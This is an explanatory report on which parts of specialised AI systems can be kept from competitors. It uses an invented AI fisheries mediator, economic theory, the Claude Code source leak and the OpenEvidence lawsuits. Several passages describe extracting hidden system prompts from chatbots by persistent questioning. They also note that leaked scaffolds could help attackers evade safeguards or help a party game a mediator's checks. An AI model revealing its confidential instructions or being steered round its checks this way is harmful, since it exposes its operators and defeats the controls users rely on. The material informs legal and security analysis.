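# Which parts of a specialised AI system can be held back, and which spread freely

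## What does it mean to hold back part of an AI system?

A specialised AI system is a general AI model that a developer has adapted to one kind of work, such as reviewing contracts, answering a bank's customers or helping governments negotiate. Besides the model, the system includes instructions, software, collections of documents, quality tests, computing time, arrangements with the organisations that use it, and the trust of the people who act on its output. Some of these parts spread easily. Anyone who sees a well-written set of instructions, for example, can paste it into another system. Others do not spread, either because a company restricts access to them, as it can with a database, or because competitors cannot simply take them, as with a good reputation.

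Whether part of an AI system can be held back matters to two groups for different reasons. Companies that sell specialised systems want to know what protects them from imitators. People who hope that AI will help states and firms reach and keep agreements worry about whether such tools will be in use before the more dangerous applications of AI arrive. A part that matters a great deal to one group can hardly matter to the other.

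### A mediator for a fishing quota

An invented example will help distinguish the parts of an AI system. Five coastal states fish the same stock of mackerel, and every autumn their delegations meet to divide the next year's catch. The talks usually overrun because each delegation hides what it would settle for, so the states hire a company that runs an AI mediator. The mediator questions each delegation in private. One delegation would give up part of its share for winter access to a neighbour's waters. The neighbour would willingly grant the access but has never admitted it, for fear of looking weak on other points. Without revealing to either what the other said, the mediator proposes a division of the catch that includes this swap. Once the season starts, it checks reported landings against the quotas.

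The design follows *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world might handle rapid progress in AI. In its sketch of automated negotiation, a trusted third party runs a neutral system that receives private information from every side, leaks none of it, and searches for deals that all sides would like. The essay acknowledges that the system can't be perfect, because impossibility theorems show that a party will sometimes do better by misleading it, and that a designer can only try to make such opportunities rare or hard for the party to spot.

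The base model is the underlying general AI model, which the company rents from a large AI developer. The developer keeps the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) on its own servers. The scaffold, often called a harness, is what the company wrote around the model: prompts, definitions of the tools the model may use, a memory that keeps each delegation's confidential information separate, steps that look up old treaties, and code that coordinates these parts. One of the prompts is the system prompt, the standing instructions that users normally do not see.

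The curated corpus is a set of selected, cleaned and labelled records. Here it holds forty years of quota agreements, with notes on which clauses failed and why, and catch records with the obvious errors removed. The evaluation data are test cases with trusted answers or grading rules, such as sixty old disputes for which retired negotiators marked the settlements that all sides could have accepted. Without them the company cannot tell whether this week's version of the mediator is better than last week's. The computing budget pays for the processing time the mediator needs to work through thousands of possible bargains.

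The last two parts lie outside the company's computers. Institutional integration covers the treaty clause that gives the mediator's proposals some standing, the data links to each ministry's vessel-tracking system, and the routines of the civil servants who read its reports. User trust is the delegations' willingness to tell the mediator things they would never tell each other.

### Rival and excludable goods

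*Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990) uses two concepts from public finance, rivalry and excludability, in a theory of economic growth. A good is rival if one party's use of it leaves less for others, and purely rival if one party's use rules out anyone else's. A good is excludable if its holder can keep others from using it. Rivalry depends only on technology, while excludability also depends on law. Romer's example of excludability is the code of a computer program, which an owner can protect with copyright or encryption.

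Rivalry and excludability usually go together, but a good can have one without the other. A parking space at a shopping centre is rival because two cars cannot use it at once, but nobody is kept out because guarding it costs more than it is worth. Any number of factories can use a product design at once, yet its owner may still be able to keep it from them. Romer contrasts the design with the ability to add, which belongs to a particular person who cannot be in two places at once. Training a second person to add costs as much as training the first, while photocopying a design costs almost nothing.

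A little algebra shows why this matters to anyone who pays for a design. Let *X* stand for the rival inputs to production, such as factories and workers, *A* for the nonrival ones, such as designs, and *F*(*A*, *X*) for output. A firm that multiplies its rival inputs by some factor λ greater than 1 can use the old design in every new factory, so

*F*(*A*, λ*X*) = λ*F*(*A*, *X*).

If better designs also raise output, then multiplying both kinds of input gives more than λ times as much:

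*F*(λ*A*, λ*X*) > λ*F*(*A*, *X*).

Romer gives the example of a firm that makes disk drives. If it doubles its factories and workers, it can produce twice the storage from the same design. If it had also spent twice the engineering hours on the design, and each drive held 50% more as a result, it would produce three times the storage. But if the firm sells each drive for what one more drive costs to make, it covers its factories and production wages and has nothing left to pay the engineers. To recover the cost of the design, it must charge more, which requires being able to stop at least some others from using the design. Romer concludes that technology is a nonrival, *partially* excludable good, since some of its benefits still leak out to everyone else.

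The mediator's scaffold fits this description closely. The company wrote it for mackerel and can adapt it to herring for little more than the cost of computing time and some expert attention. A competitor who gets a copy can adapt it just as cheaply. The table applies Romer's two terms to all seven parts. This first sorting is based on definitions, and several entries could change once there is evidence about actual copying.

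| Part of the quota mediator | Rival? | Excludable? | Why a competitor may lack it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | No, though the computing time to run it is | Yes, while its developer keeps the weights private | Often does not lack it: the developer rents it to both |
| Scaffold | No | Partly, by secrecy and copyright | The company withholds it |
| Curated corpus | No | Partly: old treaties are public, notes and raw catch records need not be | The company withholds it; the notes also took years to write |
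| Evaluation data | No | Yes: users never need to see them | The company withholds them |
| Computing budget | Yes | Yes | Each hour serves one user only |
| Institutional integration | Partly: a treaty may have room for one mediator | Partly, by exclusive contract | It takes time to build; sometimes a contract bars the way |
| User trust | No: a delegation can trust two mediators | Not in the usual sense: there is nothing to lock up | It takes time to build |

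### Withheld, used up, or slow to build

The last column mixes three different situations. Suppose that the company offers a competitor everything it has. It can hand over complete copies of the scaffold, the corpus and the evaluation data and still keep its own. It can also hand over its computing time, but must then do without it. It cannot transfer the delegations' trust, because even if it recommends the competitor, they will go on telling their secrets to the mediator they know.

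A part of an AI system is *withheld*, in the plain sense, only if its owner could hand it over the same day at no loss to itself. Competitors lack such a part because somebody keeps it secret or has a legal right to it. Teece (1986), in *Profiting From Technological Innovation* and a revised version, *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, asked why firms that pioneer a product so often lose the market to those that follow. Part of his answer is that protection is usually weak. It can be strong, as with the formula for Coca-Cola syrup, but the simplex algorithm, a mathematical method for finding the best use of limited resources, is almost impossible to protect. Imitators can often design around a patent at modest cost. A trade secret lasts only if the firm can release its product while keeping the technology behind it hidden, and written knowledge is easier to steal than knowledge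 a practitioner has only from practice.

By these standards the mediator's prompts look exposed, since they are know-how written in plain language. The company's best defence is that it runs the mediator on its own machines and shows clients only the results. Teece describes a similar arrangement in petrochemicals. Licensees of a refining process promise not to analyse the catalyst that comes with it. Breaking the promise would gain them little, because they could not work out from the finished catalyst how to make another. It is far less certain that clients would learn as little from the output of an AI system.

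Computing time is rival, meaning that hours used by one developer are unavailable to another. A competitor who lacks it needs money or a supplier with spare chips. The working hours of the few people who understand both fisheries law and machine learning are also rival because, as Romer's example of a person who can add suggests, a skilled person can't work in two places at once.

The parts that take time to build need a different theory. Dierickx and Cool (1989), in *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, objected to the idea that a firm can buy whatever its strategy requires. On their view, a business school known for its teaching cannot simply buy a reputation for research, and customers' trust comes only from a history of honest dealing. They quoted the economist Kenneth Arrow's remark that if you try to buy trust, "you already have some doubts about what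 you've bought." Barney, whose theory they were criticising, replied in *Asset Stocks and Sustained Competitive Advantage* (1989) that such accumulated assets extend his account of markets for strategic resources rather than limit it. The disagreement matters little for the mediator, because on either view a competitor that wants the delegations' trust by next autumn cannot buy it.

Dierickx and Cool compare an asset of this kind to the water in a bathtub. A firm can turn up the tap at once, but the level rises only gradually, and some water leaks away in the meantime. They add that investing twice as fast does not halve the time needed to build the asset. Crash research programmes, for example, tend to achieve less than programmes that spend the same money over a longer period. Building up one asset can also depend on having another. Firms get many ideas for improvements from their customers'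 requests, so a firm without a service network finds it harder to build up technical skill. Similarly, a mediator already at work in five ministries receives complaints from all of them that a newcomer would have to guess at.

Such an asset can still be lost. Delegates retire, and a single leaked confidence could destroy it overnight. A competitor can also make the asset unnecessary, which Dierickx and Cool call substitution. Xerox's extensive service network for its copiers lost much of its value when Canon designed a copier that needed less service. The mediator's decade of proven discretion would likewise be worth much less if the parties did not have to take anyone's word for it. Forethought suggests that for higher stakes a mediator might achieve this by running transparent code under cryptographic protection, but the same essay says that the necessary security does not exist yet.

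Teece's other idea connects the parts that are easy to copy with those that are not. An invention hardly ever earns money without what he calls complementary assets, such as manufacturing, distribution or after-sales support. Some are generic, like factory equipment that can make any running shoe. Others are specialised, meaning that the invention depends on them or they depend on it. When each depends on the other, he calls them cospecialised. Mazda's rotary engine, for example, needed its own repair shops, and the shops needed the engine. When competitors can easily imitate the core technology and one design has become generally accepted, commercial success depends on who has access to the complementary assets, and on what terms. His main example of an innovator that lost is the British firm EMI, which brought the CAT scanner to the United States in 1973. It lost its lead within six years,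 and by the eighth it had left the business to companies that started later.

A company with the best mediator but no connection to any fisheries ministry could lose the market to competitors, as EMI did. The treaty clause and the vessel-tracking links are cospecialised with the mediator, because the ministries arrange their reporting around it and it is of little use without their data. However, Teece says that complementary assets matter little before an industry settles on a dominant design, while competitors are still fighting over the design itself. AI mediation between states has no settled design, so his argument about access may apply to it only later.

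Mandal and Sinha's *Defensible Moats for Vertical AI Application Companies in a New Competitive Landscape* ranks the parts of commercial AI products from easiest to hardest to copy: workflows and user experience; the harness and its custom tools; built-in compliance with regulation; proprietary data joined to each customer's own records; and the judgement of expert practitioners, which the system learns by observing their decisions. In legal AI, they say, the underlying models are often interchangeable, and a well-funded competitor can match a good harness in time. Their cases are young companies, and much of the detail comes from the companies' own announcements, so the ranking is better read as an informed business opinion than as a measurement of how long copying takes. It also considers only competition between sellers.

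### Coordination uses, and how to bring them forward

The quota mediator is an example of a coordination use, that is, a use of AI that helps parties to find, make, monitor or enforce agreements. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) names three sorts of tool under this head: automated negotiation, automated verification and enforcement of treaties, and "structured transparency", meaning AI monitoring that could show, for instance, that nobody is building a weapon, without the usual costs of surveillance to privacy. A series of essays from the following year, Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), extends the list and files part of it under assurance and privacy. The fuller sketches cover six technologies:

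- facilitation that quickly finds where a group agrees and where it does not;
- negotiation by AI delegates through a neutral mediator;
- cheap and fast arbitration of disputes;
- networking that introduces people who have reason to deal with each other;
- checks on whether public institutions' claims match their internal records;
- confidential monitoring, in which an AI auditor reads one party's files, answers the questions both parties agreed on, and then deletes the data.

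Forethought considers facilitation fairly feasible already, but confidential monitoring difficult, because the most useful versions would need very high reliability. It also expects diplomacy to adopt such tools more slowly than business does.

Forethought argues that people who want these tools sooner need not wait for the market. They can assemble specialised datasets. They can define benchmarks, for example for the quality of automated negotiation, since a measurable target attracts developers and sometimes allows a system to train itself, as AlphaGo did by playing Go against itself. They can also build scaffolds, persuade AI companies and governments to set aside computing time, and prepare for adoption with better interfaces, a trusted brand, and institutions that are ready to use a tool when it arrives. This list is nearly the same as the mediator's list of parts. Forethought guesses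 that such work may bring obviously profitable applications forward by only weeks or a few months, but neglected ones by many months or even years, provided that better general models don't wipe out the head start. On arbitration, the later sketches add that the two main obstacles, trust and recognition by the courts, are reasons to begin early because both may take a long time to establish, like the lawn in Dierickx and Cool's example.

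Why should a few months matter? Forethought's answer is about order. When AI improves quickly, a small acceleration can be enough to put a protective capability in place before the dangerous one it is meant to counter, where otherwise it would have come after. Speeding up a protective tool also needs nobody's permission, whereas delaying a dangerous one may need wide agreement. (The essays warn that cartels and plotters could use coordination tools as well.)

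### Two kinds of lead

"Staying ahead" can therefore mean staying ahead of other providers or of harmful uses. A provider's lead over other providers is how long its system performs better, or is more widely relied on, than anyone else's. The lead over harmful uses is how long a coordination capability is in use before the dangerous capability it is meant to counter comes into use.

In the mackerel fishery, the company can have a lead over other providers and a lead over harmful uses, and the two can differ in length. Suppose the company's mediator settles the quota and starts checking landings in March. In June a competitor offers an equally good mediator, so the lead over other providers is three months. In November, fishing fleets get AI tools that forge convincing logbooks, which the checks are meant to catch, so the lead over harmful uses is eight months.

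Now suppose that the competitor could be ready in June only because the company had published its annotated collection of old quota agreements. Had the company kept the collection secret, the competitor's mediator would have gone on proposing clauses that experienced delegations know to be hopeless, and would have caught up only the following March. Secrecy would have stretched the company's lead over other providers from three months to twelve. The lead over harmful uses would still be eight months, because a skipper who wants to forge a logbook has no need of annotated treaties, and hiding them from him delays him by not a single day. (The catch records are another matter. A forger could study real ones to make false ones more plausible, so keeping those private may serve both leads.)

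Keeping the collection secret would have harmed the herring fishery next door. The company has no staff to spare for herring, so the states there are waiting for the competitor. Publishing the collection gives them a quota and working checks in June, five months before the forging tools arrive, rather than four months after.

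## How quickly do prompts, architectures and orchestration code spread?

The quota mediator's scaffold is all text, some of it prose and some of it code. Its architecture, or how the pieces fit together, could be drawn on a whiteboard. A competitor could get all of this if the company published it or leaked it by mistake, or if a user got the running product to reveal it. An employee could also take it to a new job, or the competitor could watch the mediator at work and build something similar. These routes take anywhere from minutes to years, and what the copier still lacks depends on the route.

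### Deliberate publication

OpenAI publishes the scaffold of one of its best-known tools, Codex CLI, a coding agent that lets a model read, write and run software on a programmer's own computer. The code is under the Apache 2.0 licence, so anyone may use it, change it and sell the result. OpenAI was calling the tool open source by May 2025, according to Noles (2026) in *Anthropic Leaks Claude Code, a Literal Blueprint for AI Coding Agents*, and said in October 2025 that it had trained a model, GPT-5-Codex, specifically to work with it.

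A competitor can legally download all of this in a minute, but it does not get OpenAI's internal tests, its discarded designs, or the model OpenAI fitted to the scaffold. It can rent that model only as OpenAI's customer. In Teece's terms, OpenAI gives away something others could imitate anyway and charges for a complementary asset, the model.

Noles similarly argues that a company that opens its scaffold is betting on its model, its speed of development and its distribution, while a company that keeps the scaffold closed must think it part of the "crown jewels". The second inference is weaker, because a company may also hide code to protect unannounced features, or out of habit. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes system prompts, as a footnote in Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) points out, but it kept the code of its coding agent,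 Claude Code, private.

### The Claude Code leak

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published that code when it released version 2.1.88 of Claude Code through npm, a public registry from which programmers download software. Companies usually ship such tools in a compressed form that people can hardly read, but this package also contained a source map, a 59.8-megabyte debugging file from which anyone could reconstruct the original code. IBTimes UK's *'More Open Than OpenAI'* (2026) traces the mistake to a setting that should have excluded the file. Within hours a researcher named Chaofan Shou had posted the download link on X, where millions of people saw it.

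The archive held roughly 1,900 files and more than 512,000 lines of code, a figure Noles takes from a public copy. Anthropic told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, that the release had included "some internal source code" but no sensitive customer data or credentials, and it blamed human error in packaging rather than a security breach. A security researcher Nolan consulted thought someone had bypassed the normal safeguards to save time, but Anthropic denied this. An early version of Claude Code had already exposed its code in a similar way in February 2025, and Anthropic had withdrawn that version.

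Claude Code is much more than a text interface to a model. Noles lists permission checks, a central registry of tools, dozens of commands, background jobs, links to code editors and code for coordinating several agents at once. Developers who studied the leak were most interested in how the tool handles memory. By their account, it keeps only a short index in the model's context and fetches longer notes when a task needs them. It also rewrites its notes, removes contradictions, and does not store what it could work out again from the programmer's files.

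Noles suspects that a team learns some of these rules only after watching agents confuse themselves with stale notes. His account depends on outside analysts and on a copy he had to assume was faithful, but if he is right, the leak let competitors learn those rules without going through months of trouble themselves. They can apply the rules without copying any code, since anyone who understands the idea of an index can write a different program around it.

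The weights of the Claude models did not leak, so anyone who wanted to run the code still had to rent a model from Anthropic or connect another one. The next section covers how well the scaffold works with other models. Anthropic also kept its customers and its contracts with large companies. A leaked scaffold normally starts to go out of date immediately, but this one included some features that Anthropic had not yet released. IBTimes UK mentions Kairos, a background program that tidies the agent's memory overnight, and Buddy, a virtual pet with scores for debugging and patience.

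Anthropic responded by targeting copies on the code-sharing site GitHub with takedown notices under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the American law under which websites remove copied material when its owner complains. Meanwhile a Korean developer, Sigrid Jin, had used an AI tool to rewrite the program in another programming language, Python, and posted the result as Claw-Code, which tens of thousands of GitHub users starred within hours. Others put the original on a decentralised service, where a takedown notice has no obvious recipient. Several collections of the system prompts also appeared, and the code was still easy to find on 1 April.

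(Stars are bookmarks. They show that programmers noticed Claw-Code, and leave open whether it worked as well as the program it imitated.)

Whether such a rewrite infringes copyright is unsettled. Gergely Orosz, who writes the newsletter *The Pragmatic Engineer*, declared that a "clean-room rewrite using Python violates no copyright" and that nobody could take it down. His opinion depends mostly on whether the rewrite was in fact clean-room. Traditionally, that means one group of programmers studies the original and describes what it does, and a second group, which has never seen the original, writes new code from the description. The method relies on the rule that copyright protects how a program is written but not its ideas or methods. However, translating someone else's work normally requires permission, and converting a program line by line into another language looks a lot like translation.

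Much depends on what the AI tool read. Orosz has a reasonable case if the tool worked only from a description of Claude Code's functions. But if it read the leaked files while writing, this was not a clean-room rewrite in the usual sense, however different the Python looks. One system can both describe the original and write the new code in an afternoon, so it is hard to show afterwards that the two steps were separate.

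Anthropic may also own less of Claude Code than its takedown notices implied, according to IBTimes UK. American copyright requires a human author, and Anthropic's chief executive has suggested that Claude wrote parts of the program. The same rule would leave Jin with a weak claim to whatever the AI tool wrote. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would have come much too late to stop competitors from reading the code.

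The leak may also have exposed internal processes and interfaces that could help sophisticated attackers work around existing safeguards, according to the researcher whom Nolan consulted. A leak of the quota mediator's scaffold would carry similar risks. Competitors would learn how to build a mediator, which would shorten the company's lead, and a delegation that learned how the mediator decides whether a claimed minimum is genuine could shape its own claims to pass.

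### Extraction from a running product

Programmers install Claude Code on their own machines, so Anthropic has to send them the software. The mediator's company sends its clients only answers. That protects its code, but it protects the system prompt less well, because the model receives the prompt with every question and can repeat it. OpenEvidence's *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025) uses a shop's chatbot to illustrate how the prompt and question are combined. When a customer types an order number, the software inserts it into a standing instruction to report that order's status, and the model receives both as a single text.

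In *Assessing Prompt Injection Risks in 200+ Custom GPTs*, Yu and colleagues (2023) recovered the hidden instructions of nearly all the customised chatbots they tested. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Bloomberg Law that being the first to extract a new model's system prompt had become "a competitive sport" (*Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit*, 2025). Developers can train a model to refuse, but he thought it almost impossible, at the time, to make the refusal reliable. A successful extraction reveals the prompt, or something close to it. The orchestration code, document collection and test cases stay on the developer's servers, except for any parts the developer has copied into the prompt.

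OpenEvidence, a Massachusetts company, runs a chatbot that answers doctors' questions from medical research and is free for licensed professionals in the United States. In February 2025, the month investors valued the company at $1 billion, it sued a smaller Canadian competitor, Pathway Medical, and Pathway's chief medical officer over this kind of extraction. It alleged that he had entered a Florida practitioner's identification number to gain access and then tried dozens of times to obtain the system prompt. Its claims were theft of trade secrets, breach of its terms of use, computer fraud, unfair competition and circumvention of a technical barrier to copyrighted material.

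Pathway asked the court in June 2025 to dismiss the suit. It said the whole affair consisted of one 15-minute chat in November 2024, in which the chatbot kept replying that the question was outside its scope. It argued that OpenEvidence had described attempts but had never claimed to know that one had worked. Pathway also said the officer had no American identification number because he was a licensed Canadian doctor, and that he had registered under his real name. It added that a senior OpenEvidence engineer had signed up for Pathway's product as a physician without being one.

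OpenEvidence's complaint calls the system prompt the innovation behind advanced AI systems and the source of much of a company's competitive edge, whereas Grimmelmann called it "a really thin layer of instructions to customize an existing model". The same complaint also gives a different reason for OpenEvidence's success: its system draws on new medical research as it appears, while other systems are stuck with the data they were trained on. It also mentions a content partnership with the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A competitor with the exact prompt would still have needed the research feed and the journal's content.

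OpenEvidence filed two more suits in June 2025, one against Veracity Health and the other against Doximity, a much larger network for American doctors. Doximity's engineers had allegedly posed as doctors to question OpenEvidence's chatbot, according to *Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt Injection*. In August, Doximity announced that it had bought Pathway. MedTech Spectrum's *Doximity Acquires Pathway, a Leader in AI Clinical Reference* puts the price at $63 million and says Doximity got a team, half of them physicians, and the structured medical dataset they had spent seven years assembling.

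On 23 October 2025 OpenEvidence withdrew the Pathway suit without prejudice, so it could bring the claims again. It said that pursuing them in the case against Doximity would be more efficient, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025) reported that about a week later OpenEvidence told a California court it had settled with Veracity. That left the case against Doximity, which had already asked the judge to dismiss it. The timeline in Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al* shows that by November two competitors were accusing OpenEvidence of using the courts for a smear campaign.

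This last case has also ended. OpenEvidence, Doximity and Pathway were still fighting over what evidence each had to hand over when they told the judge on 15 October 2026 that they had settled in principle (Manganis, 2026, *Medical AI Platforms Report Settlement Amid Discovery Battle*). Hughes (2026) confirmed the settlement five days later in *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*. None of OpenEvidence's three lawsuits over the questioning of a chatbot went to trial.

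### Is a prompt a trade secret?

Under the American Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information is a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, it has economic value because other people do not know it, and it is not "readily ascertainable", which means that others can't easily find it out by proper means. An owner who sues must also show that the defendant acquired, disclosed or used the secret improperly. Reverse engineering, or taking apart a lawfully obtained product, counts as proper.

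A system prompt may fail any of the three requirements for a trade secret, but the most awkward is the last, that it not be readily ascertainable. If a chatbot reveals its instructions to anyone who asks persistently enough, they look readily ascertainable. Hrdy (2025), in *OpenEvidence v. Pathway*, asked more generally whether extracting information from an AI product is lawful reverse engineering or theft. Hrdy, a law professor at Rutgers, told Bloomberg Law that in the easy cases, where a company releases its AI to the public but bans reverse engineering, the ban does not make the contents any harder to ascertain, and they "shouldn't really be a trade secret".

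OpenEvidence compared its chatbot to a bottle of soda, which a competitor may buy and taste, but whose recipe the competitor may not sneak into the factory to read. Gershenson and Pope (2026) explain in *Trade Secrets 2026* that courts usually give much less protection to what users can see than to what lies behind it. A system prompt is hard to place in either group because it is hidden from users, but the chatbot can sometimes reveal it. They conclude that the Pathway suit raised the question of how to treat such prompts but did not answer it.

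Under trade-secret law, how someone gained access to an AI product may matter more than what they typed into it. Using false credentials could count as improper means, but lawyers interviewed by Bloomberg Law doubted that a judge or jury would object to questions from someone entitled to use the product. Ideas of what is improper also change. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara, recalled that in 1970 an appeals court thought it might be improper to hire an aerial photographer to capture the layout of a construction site, which anyone can now see on Google Earth.

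The developer must have taken reasonable measures to keep its prompt secret. Terms of use that forbid extraction may support a claim for breach of contract, but they do little to protect the prompt if the model reveals it. Goldman expects that a court will eventually find a developer's measures reasonable even though someone clever got around them. Yet a developer with good defences may find it hard to prove that anyone took anything. If OpenEvidence's chatbot refused every request, as Pathway said, the prompt was well guarded, but Pathway never obtained it. If the chatbot did reveal the prompt, Pathway could argue that anyone could have got it by asking. A suit has the best chance when the defences were serious and someone had to lie or break a rule to get past them.

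Confidential information can also pass from users to the developer. In *Trinidad v. OpenAI*, a woman claimed that OpenAI had taken ideas she developed while using its public AI tool. A federal judge dismissed her claim in January 2026 because she had voluntarily shared the ideas with a company that owed her no duty of confidence. Mondaq's *Trinidad v. OpenAI* (2026) notes that the ruling does not cover business services with negotiated confidentiality terms. But the ruling suggests that if one of the mediator's engineers pastes the prompts into a personal chatbot account to improve their wording, the company may have trouble calling them secret later.

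The condition that information must get its value from being secret is easier to meet, but a company still has to say what the secret is. OpenEvidence did not disclose its prompt to the court even under seal, as Pathway pointed out. Anthropic's decision to publish its prompts makes it harder to claim that every system prompt is inherently among an AI company's most valuable assets, though it does not prove that other companies' prompts are worthless.

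### Departing staff

An engineer who changes jobs brings knowledge that leaks and chatbots don't reveal, such as which designs failed and why. If the engineer also takes files, the new employer can get the scaffold and its documentation. The old employer keeps its computing time, its customers and its remaining staff.

Prompts can spread when an employee passes them to another company, as happened in a Chinese case. National Law Review's *China’s SAMR Finds That AI Prompts and Related Materials Can Be Protected* (2026) describes a senior algorithm expert in Hangzhou who led the development of a specialised review model for his employer. While still working there, he set up his own company in his wife's name. In June 2024 he sent its researchers his employer's prompt templates, review rules and data-labelling instructions, which they used to develop a similar model.

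The city's market regulator ordered him to stop and fined him 350,000 yuan (about $50,000). Outside experts had concluded that the materials together were a trade secret because they were not public, had commercial value and were protected by confidentiality measures. The national regulator, which published the case in August 2026, said that prompts and review rules can qualify as trade secrets separately from any source code.

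This is compatible with the American professors' view, because the Hangzhou employee had signed a confidentiality agreement and had access to core files, whereas Pathway's officer was an outsider typing questions into a chatbot. The law can more easily protect a prompt against the people who write it than against the people who use the product. Even so, the regulator's decision came in May 2026, almost two years after the files left the company. A fine goes to the government, so the employer would have to bring a separate civil suit for compensation.

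In the United States, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, struggled even to get its evidence against OpenAI heard. Eight of its engineers and executives left for OpenAI in the summer of 2025, and two of them allegedly took source code or other confidential material. xAI sued OpenAI, but Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 because xAI had described what its former employees did and not what OpenAI did. Some American states let a company argue that a former employee in a similar job will inevitably use its secrets. California does not, because this would in effect forbid people to work for a competitor, as Mondaq's *XAI V. OpenAI* (2026) explains. xAI tried again and lost for good on 15 June. Lin held that asking new hires about their past work is not the same as encouraging them to steal, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*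 (2026).

A company that gets further must still show that its competitor used what it took. In an older case about design software, Autodesk pointed to peculiar bugs that a competing product shared with its own, which it said could have come only from wholesale copying. Mondaq's *The Black Box Problem In AI Trade Secret Litigation* stresses that nobody can inspect a trained model this way, because even its developers cannot trace an output to its cause. Scaffolds should be easier to check, because a stolen prompt or function stays readable. It can be found in the competitor's files, but only after a court has ordered the competitor to open them, a stage xAI never reached.

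An example from driverless lorries gives some idea of how much know-how people can take with them to a new company. TuSimple made its first fully driverless trip between two depots in 2021, about six years after its founding. It later dismissed its co-founder and chief executive, Xiaodi Hou, who started a competitor, Bot Auto, in early 2023. Bot Auto made its own fully autonomous trip within about 15 months.

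TuSimple, by then renamed CreateAI, sued and asked for an injunction, but the Texas courts refused, as National Law Review's *Texas Court of Appeals Affirms Business Court’s Denial of Trade Secret Injunction* reports. The company had shown its sensor positions to investors in a public presentation. Its method of labelling training data required a lot of manual work, and Bot Auto used a newer method that required less. The 15 months therefore reflect both what Hou remembered and progress that any newcomer in 2023 could have used. The comparison still suggests that a team with the right experience can get close to an earlier result in a fraction of the time, without taking anything a court will treat as stolen.

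### Rebuilding from observed behaviour

A competitor can learn about a system by using the product, without a leak or a new employee. OpenEvidence itself accepts that AI companies test one another's systems and improve their own accordingly. Such testing shows what questions a system asks, how it arranges an answer and what it refuses to do, but not its internal checks or the designs its developer tried and rejected. Automated search can rediscover some of those rejected designs, as a later section explains.

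Models are harder to imitate this way than the software around them, but people have become less confident of that too. In 2023 Hrdy asked a panel at a trade-secrets conference whether anyone could reverse engineer ChatGPT, and several panellists laughed. By early 2025 OpenAI was accusing the Chinese company DeepSeek of using ChatGPT's answers to develop its own model. This technique is called distillation, and the report discusses it further under training data.

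Mandal and Sinha think a well-funded competitor can match a good scaffold in time, and AI may now shorten that time. Claw-Code shows that AI can translate half a million lines of existing code into another language in hours, but it had the original to work from. A competitor that has only seen the product in use must first decide what to build, and AI coding tools help less with that than with writing the code.

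Trade secret law may not prevent this spread either. Someone who invents the same thing independently does not infringe a trade secret, and Gershenson and Pope ask whether "vibe coding", in which a person describes software and an AI writes it, may change how courts understand independent development. Suppose a programmer who has never seen Claude Code asks a model for a coding agent with a good memory, and the model has learned from discussions of the leak. It would be odd to call the resulting design independent, even though the programmer has done nothing wrong in any ordinary sense.

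An observer can learn less from watching the quota mediator than from watching a coding agent. A competitor's contact in one delegation could pass on every question and proposal, including a swap of fishing rights, but would not know what the neighbouring delegation had said to make the swap possible. The competitor could copy how the mediator conducts interviews fairly quickly. To learn how the mediator combines the answers, the competitor would have to watch several delegations at once, or build its own version and test it.

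### What earlier industries relied on

Mansfield (1985), in *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?*, asked 100 American firms how quickly competitors learned what they were doing. Competitors generally learned of a decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months, and had detailed information about how it worked within about a year of its development. The information spread as employees changed jobs, engineers talked to one another, and suppliers and customers passed it on.

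In *Imitation Costs and Patents*, Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner (1981) studied 48 new products and found that imitating one cost on average about 65% as much as developing it and took about 70% as long. Even when an imitator knew exactly what it wanted to make, it still had to build prototypes, equip a plant and start up production.

Two large surveys asked research managers how they kept their advantage in the meantime. For *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, Levin, Klevorick, Nelson and Winter (1987) had some 650 executives rate each method of protection from 1 to 7. For *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*, Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2000) asked 1,478 manufacturing laboratories what share of their innovations each method had effectively protected.

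| Method of protection | Levin and colleagues, products (1–7) | Levin and colleagues, processes (1–7) | Cohen and colleagues, products | Cohen and colleagues, processes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time | 5.4 | 5.1 | 53% | 38% |
| Secrecy | 3.6 | 4.3 | 51% | 51% |
| Patents | 4.3 | 3.5 | 35% | 23% |
| Sales and service | 5.6 | 4.6 | 43% | 31% |

Patents do poorly in both surveys, especially for processes. Secrecy ranks much higher for products in the later survey than in the earlier one, but the surveys used different questions and samples, which may explain part of the change. The results differ between products and processes because a competitor can buy a product and take it apart but can't do the same with a process kept inside a factory.

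These figures apply less well to software. When information leaked from Mansfield's firms, their competitors still had to spend years and a good deal of money turning it into a working product. The people who downloaded Claude Code's files already had everything in the product except the model. When the leaked material is the product itself, the delay that used to give firms much of their protection almost disappears. AI has also made it quicker to write the software from scratch, which shortens the lead time that the laboratories relied on most to protect their products.

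Frequent revision, however, makes leaked code go out of date. A chemical plant runs the same process for decades, but Anthropic appears to revise Claude Code often, judging by the version number 2.1.88. A competitor with the March code has a scaffold that was good in March. To keep up, it must either improve the code itself or wait for another accidental leak.

The distinction between products and processes also holds for software, although companies can choose which their scaffold resembles. A scaffold that runs on the customer's computer resembles a product, while one that runs on the company's own servers is more like a process. The mediator's company runs its scaffold on its own servers, which is the better choice for secrecy. It can reasonably hope to keep its orchestration code private for a year or more if nobody accidentally includes the code in a release or leaves with a copy. It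 should not expect the same of its prompts, because five delegations can question the system every autumn and may get it to reveal them.

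## How much of a specialised system's advantage is lost when its scaffold is copied?

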